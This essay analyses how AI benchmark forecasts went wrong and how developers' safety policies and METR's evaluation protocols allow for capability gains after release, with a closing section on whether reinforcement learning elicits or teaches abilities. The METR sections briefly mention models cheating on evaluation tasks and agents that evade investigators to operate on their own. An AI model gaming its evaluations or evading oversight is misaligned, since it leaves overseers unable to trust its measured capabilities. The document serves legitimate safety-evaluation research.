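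On Cybench, even the strong forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their weak and strong forecasts were only 11 points apart and suggested that few people had yet tried hard to raise Cybench scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 20% in their scaffold and 35% elsewhere. The strong forecast therefore extrapolated from the best work published by then, which may have been well short of what the models could do. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that all their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models that reason at length before answering.

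The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, although the outcome is less certain because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 is an average over only five of the seven tasks. If it had scored 0 on the other two, no better than the starting code, its average would have been 5 × 1.13 / 7 = 0.81, still above the forecast of 0.73. More attempts per task could explain part of the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51 in the data behind the forecast, but 0.61 when testers kept the best of 128 half-hour attempts. That gain of 0.1 is much smaller than the forecast's 0.4 error, so most of the error probably came from underestimating progress.

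### A survey of 421 forecasters

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked people to record their expectations for 2025 in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. It received 421 responses between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so about a third of the respondents answered before seeing o3's scores and two thirds answered afterwards. Most heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the respondents were more optimistic about AI progress than most people.

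The survey's official forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' median estimates. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column shows how many of these ranges contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
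| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. There were only five questions, so one very different outcome would have changed this percentage a lot.

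Respondents underestimated the Cybench score the most. The organizers told them that the best score was 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for o1. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, say that they didn't know about this result while the survey was open. The median respondent predicted a rise of 27 points, to 62%, which was 20 points too low. Adding the same rise to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which was 10 points too low. The wrong starting score could therefore explain about half of the error if respondents would have raised their forecasts by the full 10 points, though some might not have.

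Epoch AI found other reasons in the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Some people thought the tasks looked hard, and they did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. It was sensible to consider this, since only public scores counted, but this group overestimated the companies' reluctance.

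On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the starting score was misleadingly high. Epoch AI lists o3's 71.7% as the best score after the announcement, and some respondents mentioned it in their reasoning. But Binksmith and colleagues did not accept it, because o3 had been given five attempts at each task. They counted only single attempts, arguing that a working programmer can't check a solution against the benchmark's hidden tests. The best score they accepted in December 2024 was 62%.

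Anyone who started from 71.7% therefore started about 10 points too high for a question about single attempts. Much of that gap soon closed, as the best accepted score reached 70% by May 2025. The mismatch probably explains part of the median's 7-point overestimate. Its effect was smaller than it could have been because some respondents had started from the older figure of 55%.

Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. Faulty tasks were unlikely to be the cause, because other analyses put their share at 5% to 10%, and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's own tests. The later score of 97% in a simple scaffold confirms that 81% was not a ceiling. But 97% is higher than expected if 5% of the tasks were faulty, so someone may have repaired tasks by then, or the models may have memorized some answers.

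OSWorld tests whether an agent can carry out simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6% without explaining why. The change raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to almost 13. It also put the best agent above the 72.4% that computer science students had scored, so a forecast that AI would match the students by the end of 2025 went from wrong to right after the first results came out.

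Some respondents gave low forecasts for OSWorld because they reasonably thought language models were poor at interpreting screens. But according to Epoch AI, agents can do much of the benchmark without a graphical interface. Few people seem to have known this at the time. OSWorld's maintainers also revised most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of tasks rely on live web pages, so part of the rise from 24.5% may come from changes to the test.

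The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right because two large errors offset each other. Respondents who answered before the o3 announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. If more people had answered early, the combined median would have been too low.

The starting and final scores also came from different testers. OpenAI reported the starting score, about 25% for o3, and Epoch AI measured the final one. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was only 18.7%. If its tests underestimated the best model of late 2025 by a similar 5 or 6 points, OpenAI's methods would have given about 46%, and a forecast of 40% would look slightly too low.

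The close match on RE-Bench depends on the two tasks that Gemini 3 Pro did not attempt. It would have needed to average about 1.03 on those two to reach the forecast overall score of 1.1. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the five benchmarks as those who expected it later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively (higher is better), and a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The organizers' starting scores may have affected individual rankings, because high forecasts scored well where the starting score was too low and badly where it was too high. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, came 10th of 413. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that he and two colleagues did particularly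 well on Cybench, but that his worst result was on SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high.

### AI 2027 and its starting score

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. It predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the starting score as 72% and the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score therefore rose by 2.5 points, 19% of the predicted 13-point rise. The group called progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow.

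*AI 2027* does not say where the 72% came from, but it almost certainly involved more than one attempt per task. Single-attempt scores on the public leaderboard were between about 62% and 65% in April 2025. The two higher scores available were o3's 71.7%, which rounds to 72%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%, for which Anthropic had run several attempts in parallel. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also helped run the AI Digest survey, which did not accept o3's figure.

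The final score, however, seems to come from a single attempt. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 scored 72.5% on one attempt and 79.4% with extra computation, while Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. Opus 4.1's 74.5% is a plausible improvement on Opus 4's 72.5%, but would be a large drop from 79.4%.

Anthropic got the higher scores by having the model write several solutions to each problem, discarding any that failed the software's visible tests, and using another model to choose among the rest. None of these steps used the hidden tests that decide the score. A company could do the same with a real programming problem, so 80.2% is a fair measure of what Sonnet 4 could do with more compute.

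The table shows what share of the predicted rise took place when the start and end scores use the same kind of budget. The target is 85% in every row.

| Comparison | Start | Mid-2025 | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As graded | 72% | 74.5% | 2.5 / 13 = 19% |
| Several attempts at both ends | 72% | 80.2% | 8.2 / 13 = 63% |
| One attempt at both ends | 62% to 65% | 74.5% | 54% to 48% |

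The second row may still understate the forecast's accuracy. If Opus 4.1 had gained as much from extra attempts as Opus 4 did, it would have scored about 81.4%, and 72% of the predicted rise would have taken place. The starting score may also have been easier to get. If it was o3's, the model got credit when any of five attempts passed the hidden tests, while Anthropic's method had to choose one solution without seeing those tests. OpenAI's codex-1 reached about 84% in mid-2025 when success on any of eight attempts counted. Using that score as the outcome, 91% of the predicted rise took place, though allowing eight attempts is more generous than allowing five.

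The prediction of 85% was too high in every case, but the mismatch affects how large the error looks. The AI Futures Project found that its quantitative predictions overall were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. That pace is calculated slightly differently from the shares in the table, but a share of 50% to 70% would make progress on SWE-bench Verified fairly typical rather than surprisingly slow.

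A model's score can also depend on which tasks the developer includes. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. The model's score of 74.9% would be about 71.5% if the missing tasks counted as failures. The forecast is about as wrong by either figure as it is under the official grading.

New models such as Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored above 85% on SWE-bench Verified by April 2026, about eight months after the end of summer 2025. Their scores do not show that mid-2025 models could have reached 85%.

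### A virology test that AI passed early

The fourth case involves a much larger error, and elicitation explains little of it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the risk that AI might help someone cause an epidemic. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

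One question was when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures knowledge of how to fix problems in virology experiments. The participants' median answer was after 2030.

Nobody had yet compared AI models with such teams. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the comparison was made after the forecasts because participants had said that AI matching a top team would greatly increase the risk. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, ran it with the institute and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team. According to TIME, a SecureBio researcher had been testing models on virology problems during the survey, without the forecasters' knowledge.

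The result is for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released to the public in April 2025. The participants could not have tested it, and the study does not show that any model available to them would have passed. It therefore does not establish that they were predicting something that had already happened. The institute says that some of the capabilities appeared in the months after the survey.

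The participants expected to wait more than five years for something that happened within a few months. Better prompts or larger budgets could have brought the first success forward by a few months at most, which would barely change the size of the error. They misjudged how close AI already was, and a published comparison between virologists and the models of 2024 would probably have helped them more than a better scaffold.

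The mistake affected the experts' other answers. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. An expert who accepts the test result should therefore give an estimate closer to 1.5%, unless the result changes their mind about how much the test matters.

People who answered the AI Digest survey made a similar error. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025. Epoch AI records the answer as yes, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.49. The organizers had expected to leave the question unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced the system of risk levels used in the question.

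Forecasts about AI and biology have also been too high. In a later study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of a randomized trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without AI. The forecasters and experts overestimated how much AI would help. The trial measured what novices got out of the models, and an experienced user might have got more, so the result does not show that the strong scores on the written virology test were wrong.

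### Separating elicitation from misjudged progress

The table shows estimates of how much of each error came from elicitation, including differences in the number of attempts. For *AI 2027*, the error is 10.5 points under the official grading. Giving Sonnet 4 credit for parallel attempts reduces this to 4.8, so elicitation accounts for about 5.7 points.

| Forecast | Error | Part due to elicitation |
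|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, weak | 23 points too low | Probably all |
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, strong | 6 points too high | Probably little |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench, strong | 16 points too low | Unknown |
| Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench | 0.4 too low | Perhaps a quarter |
| Survey, Cybench | 20 points too low | Up to half |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified | 7 points too high | Some |
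| Survey, OSWorld | 13 points too low | Unknown, since the test changed |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 10.5 points too high | About half |
| Biology study, virology test | More than 5 years too late | Little |

The estimates for the survey assume that people forecast by adding an expected rise to the latest score. Many respondents did reason from recent scores or rates of improvement, but others gave a round number or argued from how hard the tasks looked, and a corrected starting score would have changed their forecasts less.

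Elicitation pushed errors in both directions. A starting score that was too low probably made the Cybench forecasts too low, and multi-attempt starting scores probably made the SWE-bench Verified forecasts too high. Weak tests that cause a resolver to miss a success bias results in only one direction, but here the forecaster's starting score can be wrong as well as the outcome. Recording how testers obtained the starting score would have exposed both mismatches before anyone graded the forecasts.

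The remaining errors are mostly ordinary misjudgments, which later improvements in scaffolds would not excuse. Respondents thought companies would hide their hacking scores, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in programming than occurred, and the biology experts underestimated how well models could already troubleshoot an experiment.

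## How do safety rules allow for gains after release?

Underestimating a model gives a forecaster a worse Brier score, but it can lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A finding that the model can't do this is also a prediction that no later user will get it to. For this to hold, B(t), the best score anyone knows how to get, has to stay below some danger level for as long as the model is in use. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so the prediction has no end date.

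Safety rules often combine several ways of allowing for later gains. A developer can act before a model's score reaches the danger level, test the model again after release, or have its own staff try as hard as later users might to draw out the model's capabilities.

### Acting before the score reaches the danger level

In an example protocol for testing AI agents that might cause serious harm on their own, METR (2024) asks developers to add a safety margin to a model's measured score before comparing it with a danger threshold. The margin covers what the model might do after some months of further elicitation. METR includes it because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve the model too, particularly if they steal the weights.

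The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, so that level n covers tasks of between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. The tester averages the model's success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and converts it to hours:

H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on all tasks of a few minutes, 94% at the next level, then 80%, 50% and 10%, and never on anything longer. L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. Suppose a new scaffold raises the 50% to 70% and the 10% to 30%. L becomes 3.74 and H becomes 3.0 hours. (METR's later time horizons come from a fitted curve, so they are not directly comparable with H.)

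A developer can use such figures to decide when to act. If an agent would need a horizon of 8 hours to be dangerous, and later elicitation might quadruple a model's horizon, the developer should act once a model's measured horizon reaches 2 hours.

It is hard to know whether quadrupling is the right assumption. METR's work on GPT-4's scaffold in 2024 added only 8 points to its score, but the best models' horizons on hacking tasks grew about sevenfold when AISI allowed them 20 times as many tokens. A model that measured 2 hours under AISI's lower token limit could pass the 8-hour mark under the higher one, without anyone inventing a new method.

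METR's protocol guards against this mistake by requiring, from the start, a computing budget for each task of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If a skilled worker earns $50 an hour, an 8-hour task gets at least $800. By comparison, AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

METR did not feel able to defend a general rule for turning scores into precautions. It offered only what it called a very conservative bound: if H is below 1 hour, the model is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in effective training computation. When a model crosses an early threshold, METR thinks the right response will often be to pause and build better tests, because the crossing may be a false alarm. It also warns that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the result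 it wants.

Anthropic tried a fixed margin and later dropped it. The original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, called for a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The buffer was measured in effective compute, which expresses an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Davidson and colleagues used a similar measure, compute-equivalent gain, and found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a 20-fold one. A single technique could therefore use up a sixfold buffer, at least on the tasks where it works and if the testers hadn't already applied it.

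In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further scaling and research, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to give a precise figure. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

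### Testing again after release

A safety margin only has to cover the gains that arrive before the next test, so more frequent testing allows a smaller margin. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. The October 2024 revision of its safety policy extended the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to run tests instead of improving them.

The first-year review reports that, under this pressure, one round of tests finished three days late because the teams were still working on elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or taking the best of several answers, more than two years after Wei and colleagues had shown how much step-by-step prompting could improve results. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much capability.

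The longer interval requires a larger margin. If a round of testing takes a month, a developer on a three-month schedule may rely on old results for four months, and one on a six-month schedule for seven. If elicitation improves at a steady rate, the margin for the six-month schedule has to cover 75% more improvement. The change is worthwhile only if the extra time makes each test much better.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed two triggers for a full assessment of a new or existing model. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky domains. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. The threshold was therefore six months however much these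 methods had raised scores, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an earlier assessment.

To pass the assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Methods counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one.

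The exception for surprising advances makes the finding hard to score. Suppose a new scaffold had taken one of Anthropic's models past a threshold four months after a test. Anthropic could have said that the advance was surprising, and the original finding would still have been correct. The policy had no criterion for what counted as surprising. It required informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve results before the next round of testing. If Anthropic published these forecasts, outsiders could use them to judge what it had expected.

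Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The policy no longer has the six-month trigger for accumulated elicitation. Instead, under Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The table compares the three approaches.

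| | 2023 policy | October 2024 to February 2026 | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Three months | Six months of accumulated elicitation, or a fourfold increase in effective compute | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Allowance for later gains | Sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts and some headroom | No set method |
| Elicitation effort | 1% of compute | Enough to match realistic attackers | No set standard |

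The new policy is stricter in one respect because the reports continue to cover an old model for as long as the public can use it, even if nothing suggests that it has improved. But while the policy calls for each model's test results and other evidence, it does not explicitly require Anthropic to repeat the tests with the latest methods. It also lets the company analyze similar models together. A new report could therefore rely partly on old test scores.

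The rules for updates between reports also focus on new models. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If outsiders find a much better way to use a model that is already public, neither rule clearly applies, and Anthropic can wait until the next regular report to address the discovery.

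Other rules combine repeated tests with a margin. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or change the threshold if progress is too fast for the margin. Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for gains after the assessment. It also calls for companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

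Even frequent tests become less informative as models approach a threshold. A tester can badly underestimate a model that is far below the threshold and still correctly conclude that it falls short, but near the threshold even a small elicitation gap can make that conclusion wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgment than it would like.

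### Trying as hard as later users

A developer can reduce the gap at release by giving its testers every advantage a later user might have. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals, and to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

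OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, similarly calls for testing with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also calls for fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to release the weights. The framework treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is consistent with the earlier argument that failed attempts can't prove inability.

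Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger model to do as well as possible in biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might, and compared the results with those of other models. The fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "high" level of risk in both areas. OpenAI took this as support for releasing the weights.

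The comparison is more informative than a test of the ordinary model, because the testers did what an attacker would otherwise do after release. However, it depends on an earlier assessment of o3, which could have underestimated that model's abilities. o3 also matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, so a model can be worse than o3 and still know a lot about biology. Finally, the study used 2025 methods, but people can fine-tune gpt-oss with methods they discover later.

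Whether a developer's testers can stand in for later users depends on who those users are. A team of 100 full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for individual terrorists, since it has more people and probably more skill. But it can't stand in for all future machine learning researchers, who over several years may invent scaffolds and training methods that no team could have found before release. Someone with little skill can then copy them.

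One reply is that a developer doesn't have to anticipate all of this at once if it keeps control of the model. It can divide a long release into short periods and test the model at the start of each with the best methods then known. Its testers read the same published research as the attackers, so they can stay ahead of the attackers without outdoing the whole research community. The developer still has to forecast how much elicitation will improve during each period, but forecasting three months ahead is easier than forecasting five years ahead. If a test or a new publication shows the forecast was too low, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

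This approach works well for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it fails if somebody steals the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore left a margin for theft in the months after a test, though it described the effects as very hard to estimate. The approach also fails for open-weight models like gpt-oss, because developers can keep testing them and warn people about the results but can't take the weights back. The margin for these models has to cover all later elicitation, and the evidence on gains after release covers only a few years.

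Monitoring also requires somebody to keep testing old models. As the SWE-bench leaderboards showed, outsiders test some models many times and others hardly at all. A developer that relies on public results may learn a lot about better elicitation for a popular model and almost nothing about it for another model that people still use.

### METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain and defend the resources to run independently. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 and that, if existing trends held, OpenAI's further development over the next six months was unlikely to create either danger.

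The model's time horizon at 50% success was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then checked whether it had badly underestimated the model:

- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.
- It tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which gave an estimated horizon of less than an hour, well below the result with METR's own scaffold.
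- It removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the horizon to about 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It also counted cheating as success. Together with the removal of the faulty tasks, this gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours.

METR had about two weeks and could not find out for itself whether OpenAI knew of better methods. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. The assurance also covers only methods that OpenAI already knew, which are the part of any later gain that is easiest to anticipate.

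For the projection, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons for the model and plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It extended each combination into the future, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model by then. It then used the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable variations of the method would give a result below 20 hours.

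METR then had to show that even a 20-hour horizon would be safe. A model with this horizon fails half the time on tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and METR expected it to reach 80% success only on tasks about a quarter as long, so somebody would have to check its work. If checking takes a fraction r of the time the work used to take, the model can't speed up the work by more than a factor of 1/r. METR thought r would be above 10% in at least some areas, which would rule out a tenfold speedup there. It also argued that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tests, and that to operate independently they would have to reliably evade the police and fraud investigators.

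This last argument partly offsets the elicitation problem. A benchmark score can be lower than the model would get with better elicitation and still overstate how useful the model is at work. But scaffolds that help agents recover from mistakes could reduce the difference between their performance on tests and in real work, so METR's experience with earlier agents may not hold for the same models a year later.

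The best later measurement to compare with the projection is METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, two months after the projected date. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours, still below the upper projection of 13 hours 25 minutes. However, the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to establish that the projection held, and METR had revised its time-horizon measure in the meantime.

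Growth still outpaced both trends METR had described, one in which horizons doubled every seven months and a more recent one in which they doubled every four. Over the seven months from November to June, the slower trend would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5.4 hours and the faster one to 9.1 hours, but the result was 11 hours. A developer who had planned for the slower trend with no margin would have expected a horizon about half as long.

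The comparison also depends on how METR treats cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the horizon by about an hour, which didn't change METR's conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon would have been far above METR's 20-hour limit if runs with cheating were either counted as successes or left out, so a safety rule that relied on the limit would have had to specify how to treat those runs.

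The tests may not have been able to measure such long horizons reliably. In the 2025 report, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full set of tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty ones. METR used these figures as lower bounds on the longest horizon its tests could measure. The projection of 13 hours 25 minutes falls between them, so METR could not be sure that the same tests would show when a model had reached it.

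METR made the projection on the condition that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computation. Without the condition, the projection would have been much less certain. But METR did not say how large a breakthrough or increase had to be to violate the condition, so if GPT-5.6 Sol had clearly exceeded 20 hours, people could have disagreed about whether the projection was wrong or the condition had been violated.

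## Which later results should count for the model that was predicted?

Months after a model's release, someone may get a score above the predicted threshold by training the model further, running it hundreds of times or telling it where to look. Whether that score counts depends on what the forecaster was predicting. A forecast about what customers will get from a product needs tighter limits on these methods than a safety claim about what a determined attacker could do with the same weights. If the question is unclear about which kind of prediction it covers, the resolver has to decide after seeing the result, when everyone knows which forecasters the decision will help.

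### Training the model further

A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so a score obtained with one clearly counts for the predicted model. Light fine-tuning changes the weights a little, but it usually counts as elicitation when its purpose is to bring out an ability the model already has. But the training examples can also teach the model the task, and the more training there is, the harder it is to tell elicitation from teaching.

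The most disputed case is large-scale reinforcement learning. Developers improve reasoning with a form called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Because the program only marks each answer right or wrong and provides no worked solutions, the whole gain can seem like something the model could already do.

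Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes roughly this view. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 team improving a car's aerodynamics over a season while keeping the same engine and chassis. In one of its examples, better post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48, with most of the earlier training unchanged. The post also says that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

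*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. It compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

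On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably and can even narrow the range of problems it solves. By contrast, they found that a model trained through *distillation*, on the written reasoning of a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each had.

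A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

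Luck can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found, though. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved, and for five of the six problems they could judge, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

Work from 2026 suggests that training does both things at once. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula

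pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If p is 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so making the model more reliable on that problem can't raise pass@256 any further. Most of the training goes into such problems, and it also makes the model's answers less varied, which costs it some rare successes elsewhere.

They then followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The experiments used one training set and models with about 7 billion parameters, so the balance between gains and losses may differ for the largest models.

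A model that fails all 256 attempts at a task may still be able to succeed. If its chance of success on each attempt is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. So part of what looks like new ability may be the model succeeding more often at something it could already do on rare occasions.

Agents may have more to gain from training than models that only write an answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents on questions that need two successive searches, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew. The authors see this as a real expansion of ability, but the trained agent solved only five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model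 solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time.

In *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026), Qu argued that to tell whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, researchers must first measure whether the base model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever puts the steps together. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings and then asked them to chain the operations. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 chained problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

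After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third solved 48% on a single attempt. Qu later found that the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before this training, so it had a few successes to learn from. After Qu showed one of the failing models 100 examples of chained problems, reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt score from 6% to 45%. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result on chained algebra problems, where reinforcement learning did not help unless earlier fine-tuning had included some chained examples.

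A gain that comes only from greater reliability can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 20 steps about 1% of the time. If training raises the figure for each step to 98%, without teaching the model any new step, it will complete all 20 about 67% of the time.

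A resolver can't rely on a test of whether the ability was "already there", because the result depends on how many attempts the tester makes and whether rare successes count. Testing only the trained model doesn't help either, since *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes training that raised the average score but produced a model that no longer solved some problems the base model had sometimes solved.

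A limit on the amount of training is easier to apply. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed needed fine-tuning that cost less than 1% of the original training, so a question could allow that much and treat a model with more fine-tuning as a new model. Developers rarely publish their training costs, so it may work better to set the limit as a number of examples or a sum of money. The question should also exclude distillation from a stronger model, because the extra ability may come from that model.

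Safety claims about open-weight models need a different rule. An attacker with the weights can add abilities through reinforcement learning or distillation, and the harm to a victim is the same wherever the ability came from. A later result should therefore count if a realistic attacker could afford to produce it.

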